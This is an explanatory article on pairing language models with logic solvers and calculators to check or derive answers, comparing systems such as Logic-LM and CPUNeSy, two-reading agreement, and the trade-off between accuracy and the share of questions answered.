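A customer asks whether they can return a sale coat that arrived ten days ago and has no faults. The shop's chatbot says yes, because 30 days have not passed. The question and answer translate to days = 10, sale = true, faulty = false and return allowed = true. The solver finds that these values contradict the formula, which makes "return allowed" false for any sale item that is not faulty.

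The chatbot receives this conflict as feedback and writes a new answer saying that the customer cannot return the coat, because it was in the sale and is not faulty. For the second check, the solver assumes the opposite of the new answer and looks for a contradiction. It finds one, so the new answer follows from the policy and the facts. If the customer had not mentioned the coat's condition, neither answer would contradict the policy and the facts, and the chatbot would have to ask about it.

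This correction is an override, so the chatbot may make the same mistake with the next customer.

Amazon sells such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks. As the company describes it, the service turns a policy document into logical rules that customers can read and edit, then reports whether a chatbot's answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on missing facts. A person can review the rules once and use them for many answers, but a language model still has to translate each new question and answer into logic.

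The same idea works for single steps of written reasoning. Safe, a 2025 system for mathematics, translates each step of a solution into the language of the proof checker Lean and tries to prove it. This can show where a solution goes wrong. A failed proof is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction, though, because the step may be true but too hard for the prover.

### Letting the solver do the reasoning

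*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first systems to give a language model feedback from a solver. The model only translates the problem, and a solver works out the answer rather than checking one the model has already given. The system uses four solvers for different kinds of problem, including one for deduction from rules and one for puzzles about putting objects in order.

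If a formula does not run, the model receives the formula, the solver's error message and examples of common errors with their corrections. It keeps trying until the formula runs or it reaches a limit. If the formula still does not run, the system uses the answer the model gives when it reasons in writing.

The table shows results for GPT-4, in per cent, before any retries.

| Problems | Model answers directly | Model reasons in writing | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
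|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step deduction (PrOntoQA) | 77.4 | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Facts and rules in plain language (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
| Logic problems written by experts (FOLIO) | 69.1 | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| Putting objects in order (LogicalDeduction) | 71.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| Law school admission test (AR-LSAT) | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

The solver helped on four of the five sets. On ProofWriter, its advantage over written reasoning grew from 7.1% on problems that need no deduction to 39.4% on the longest ones. This makes sense because a longer chain of deductions is no harder for the solver, and the text is not much harder to translate.

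On PrOntoQA, however, GPT-4 did much worse with the solver. Every translation ran without an error message, but 16.8% of them gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 got 1.2% wrong when it reasoned in writing without the solver.

### Errors the solver reports and errors it cannot detect

A formula may break the grammar of the logic. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 wrote "Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9", which is invalid in the logic it was supposed to use. The solver reports such errors, and retrying often fixes them.

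A valid formula may also mean something different from the text. In another example, GPT-4 confused "above" and "below" and so put two people in the wrong order. The solver doesn't have the original sentence, so it uses whatever order it is given.

The results on FOLIO show how common such errors can be. The set has 204 problems, and the published percentages imply that 163 of GPT-4's translations ran at first and 175 ran after retries. About nine of the 12 additional translations gave the right answer. But 35 of the 175 gave a wrong answer, and the solver reported no error that would have prompted the model to try again. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a separate module to judge whether a formula matches the text.

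In a system that checks answers, a mistranslation can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the model leaves the exception for faulty items out of the shop's formula. A customer with a faulty sale coat asks about a return, and the chatbot correctly says yes. The solver reports a contradiction, so the chatbot changes its answer to no, which passes the second check.

A premise can also be false even when the translation is correct. If the coat arrived 40 days ago but the customer says 10, the solver will confirm that a return is allowed. Checking premises against a source helps only if the source is right. Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), which describes a small group's test of such a check, gives the example of a passage that names Sydney as Australia's capital. The passage supports the answer "Sydney", but the correct answer is Canberra.

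### Limiting what the model may write

A language model can also give the solver the answer as a premise, and the solver will then return it as a conclusion. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this by controlling which facts a model can add to the solver's store.

In their legal test, the rules come from Chinese contract law and are fixed in advance. The model may describe a case only in terms that never appear as the conclusion of a rule. In one case, Chen and Zhou sign a subscription form in which they agree to conclude a service contract within 30 days, and Chen then refuses without cause. The question is whether Zhou can claim damages. The model may write four facts:

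- the document is a subscription form
- it provides for a future contract
- its parties and subject are clear
- Chen refuses to conclude the contract

The solver then applies the rules to these facts. From the first three, it derives that the form is a preliminary contract. From that and the refusal, it derives that Chen has failed in a duty to conclude the main contract, and so Zhou can claim damages. The model cannot write "Zhou can claim damages" or "this is a preliminary contract" as a fact, because those terms are conclusions of rules and can enter the store only when a rule's conditions hold.

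The system also has the model read each case twice and answers only if both readings lead to the same result. In a test on contracts, another call to a language model checks each fact that contributed to the answer against the document.

The restriction on terms seems to help. With a wider choice of terms, the model sometimes wrote the conclusion in question as a fact, and 9 of the 235 answers on which two readings agreed were wrong, compared with none of 233 under the restriction. Li and colleagues caution that the model's other facts also differed between these runs. The restriction was also only an instruction in the prompt at the time. They later added a filter and replayed the recorded facts through it. None of these facts broke the restriction, and the filter rejected all 120 forbidden conclusions they deliberately inserted.

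A permitted fact can still be false. Of 1,804 facts the model wrote, 72 did not exactly match the reference facts, though some of these may have only been worded differently.

### When two readings share a mistake

The legal test has 240 questions, each requiring two to four steps. In half of them, one link in the middle of the argument is missing, so the conclusion does not follow. Li and colleagues ran the test with five language models. The table gives percentages. Its second column shows each model's better result from two attempts without a solver, one of which included the relevant rules as text.

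| Model | Without solver | Solver, one reading | Two readings: share answered | Two readings: right among answered | Two readings: right among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | 87.9 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| K2.6 | 88.3 | 96.3 | 94.6 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.9 | 96.2 | 93.8 | 99.1 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.0 | 84.6 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek | 84.6 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 83.6 | 76.7 |

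For K3, nearly all of the improvement came from the solver. The two-reading system gave no wrong answers, while a single reading gave two, but it also gave four fewer right answers and used twice as many tokens. No errors in 233 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.3%.

The solver lowered accuracy with Qwen and DeepSeek. A second reading did not help much, probably because these models often made the same mistake twice. When the two readings agree, the system gives the answer, whether or not it is right. The figures imply that DeepSeek's readings agreed on a wrong answer 36 times, compared with twice for GLM-5.2.

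Comparing two readings of the same case catches most mistakes that occur independently, but none that the model repeats. Suppose a model misreads 10% of yes-or-no cases, and each reading errs independently. Two readings then agree on the right answer in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and on the wrong one in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The system withholds its answer in the other 18%, so only about 1.2% of the answers it gives are wrong. Now suppose the model misreads the same 10% of cases every time. The two readings always agree, so the system withholds nothing and 10% of its answers are wrong.

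Checking the facts against the source removes some of these shared mistakes. In the test on contracts, two readings by a newer DeepSeek model agreed on a wrong answer in 252 of 2,091 cases. The source check withheld 63 of these (25%), along with 51 right answers. For another model, Seed 2.0 Lite, it withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 right ones. Li and colleagues note that the checker may misread a passage in the same way as the model that extracted the fact.

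Whether such a check is worth using depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. For DeepSeek, the check prevents 63 wrong answers and withholds 63 + 51 = 114 answers in all. Ignoring the computation required, it is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer is at least 114 / 63 ≈ 1.8 times as bad as a missing one. For Seed, the threshold is 22 / 8 = 2.75.

### Accuracy and the share answered

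A system that withholds doubtful answers can become more accurate on the questions it does answer without getting any more of them right. The clearest example in Li and colleagues' study is a test of 1,100 questions about patients' notes. The model extracts values from a note, and one of 55 exact calculators then works out the result, such as a risk score. The table gives percentages. "Model alone" means the model received the formulas as text and did the calculation itself.

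| Model and method | Share answered | Right among answered | Right among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 100.0 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Seed, calculator, one reading | 88.1 | 89.4 | 78.7 |
| Seed, calculator, two readings | 78.0 | 92.9 | 72.5 |
| Seed, two readings, then model alone for the rest | 100.0 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek alone | 100.0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek, calculator, one reading | 82.9 | 90.4 | 74.9 |
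| DeepSeek, calculator, two readings | 66.6 | 95.2 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek, two readings, then model alone for the rest | 100.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |

DeepSeek with two readings had the highest accuracy in the table on the questions it answered. But it answered only two-thirds of all the questions and got far fewer right than DeepSeek alone. Requiring a second reading removed 53 wrong answers and 126 right ones.

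The total improved only when the system had another way to answer the questions it had declined. DeepSeek alone answered about 81% of those correctly, which raised the total to 90.4%. These extra answers are unchecked, so a user would need to know which ones they are.

Given the correct values, the calculators produced the reference answer to every question, so the remaining mistakes came from extracting the values. In a supplementary run, GPT-5.2 with two readings answered 72.0% of the questions and got 91.2% of those right.

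InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, found a similar pattern in a benchmark of six reliability layers. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks did better than paid models. The article recommends replacing generated text with exact lookups where possible, and improving extraction before adding more checks, because a check cannot supply a value that extraction missed. It also recommends tracking yield (how much usable output the whole system produces) as well as accuracy.

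Voting can fail even when the model does produce the right answer. In Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B answered each of a set of difficult science questions 100 times. Its first answer was right for 42.9% of the questions, its most common answer was right for 45.5%, and at least one of its 100 answers was right for 82.8%. The last figure overstates what a perfect checker could add, since the questions were multiple choice and some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, but voting still closed very little of the gap between the first answer and this figure.

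Grainulation's test is a partial exception because its system could switch to a different answer instead of withholding one. Five small models answered each question and cited passages, and a fixed rule chose among the answers based on whether the passages supported them. The group reports 91 corrected answers and 12 new mistakes. However, a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the passages, so the gain did not come from the small models and the rule alone.

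### What stronger models change

A solver adds less when the model already reasons well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* (Jerge and Evans, 2025) found that methods that greatly improve weaker models often don't help better ones. GPT-4's results on PrOntoQA are an early example, since translating the problems introduced more errors than the solver removed. In the legal test, one reading with the solver raised K3's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, but GLM-5.2, the most accurate model without a solver, gained only 3.3. With two readings, GLM-5.2 got no more questions right than it did without the solver.

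How consistently a model translates a case into facts seems to matter at least as much as how well it reasons. Qwen was more accurate than K3 without a solver but became less accurate with one.

Language models have also become much better at checking text directly, without translating it into logic. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors models find in papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one model found the error in 99% of papers that contained only one. Unlike a solver, a model that reads the paper can detect that a premise is false or that a formula does not match the text. But these figures do not count false alarms, and a model cannot guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises.

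Solvers keep a clearer advantage on long chains of rules. On the legal questions with a missing link, K3 got 69.2% right when it reasoned in writing and 75.8% when it also had the rules. Li and colleagues report that its accuracy stayed below 80% even with about three times as much computation. With the solver and one reading, K3 got 99.2% right. They examined 12 wrong answers from the runs without CPUNeSy, and each had skipped exactly one step. A solver cannot skip a step, because it applies a rule only when all of the rule's conditions are in its store.
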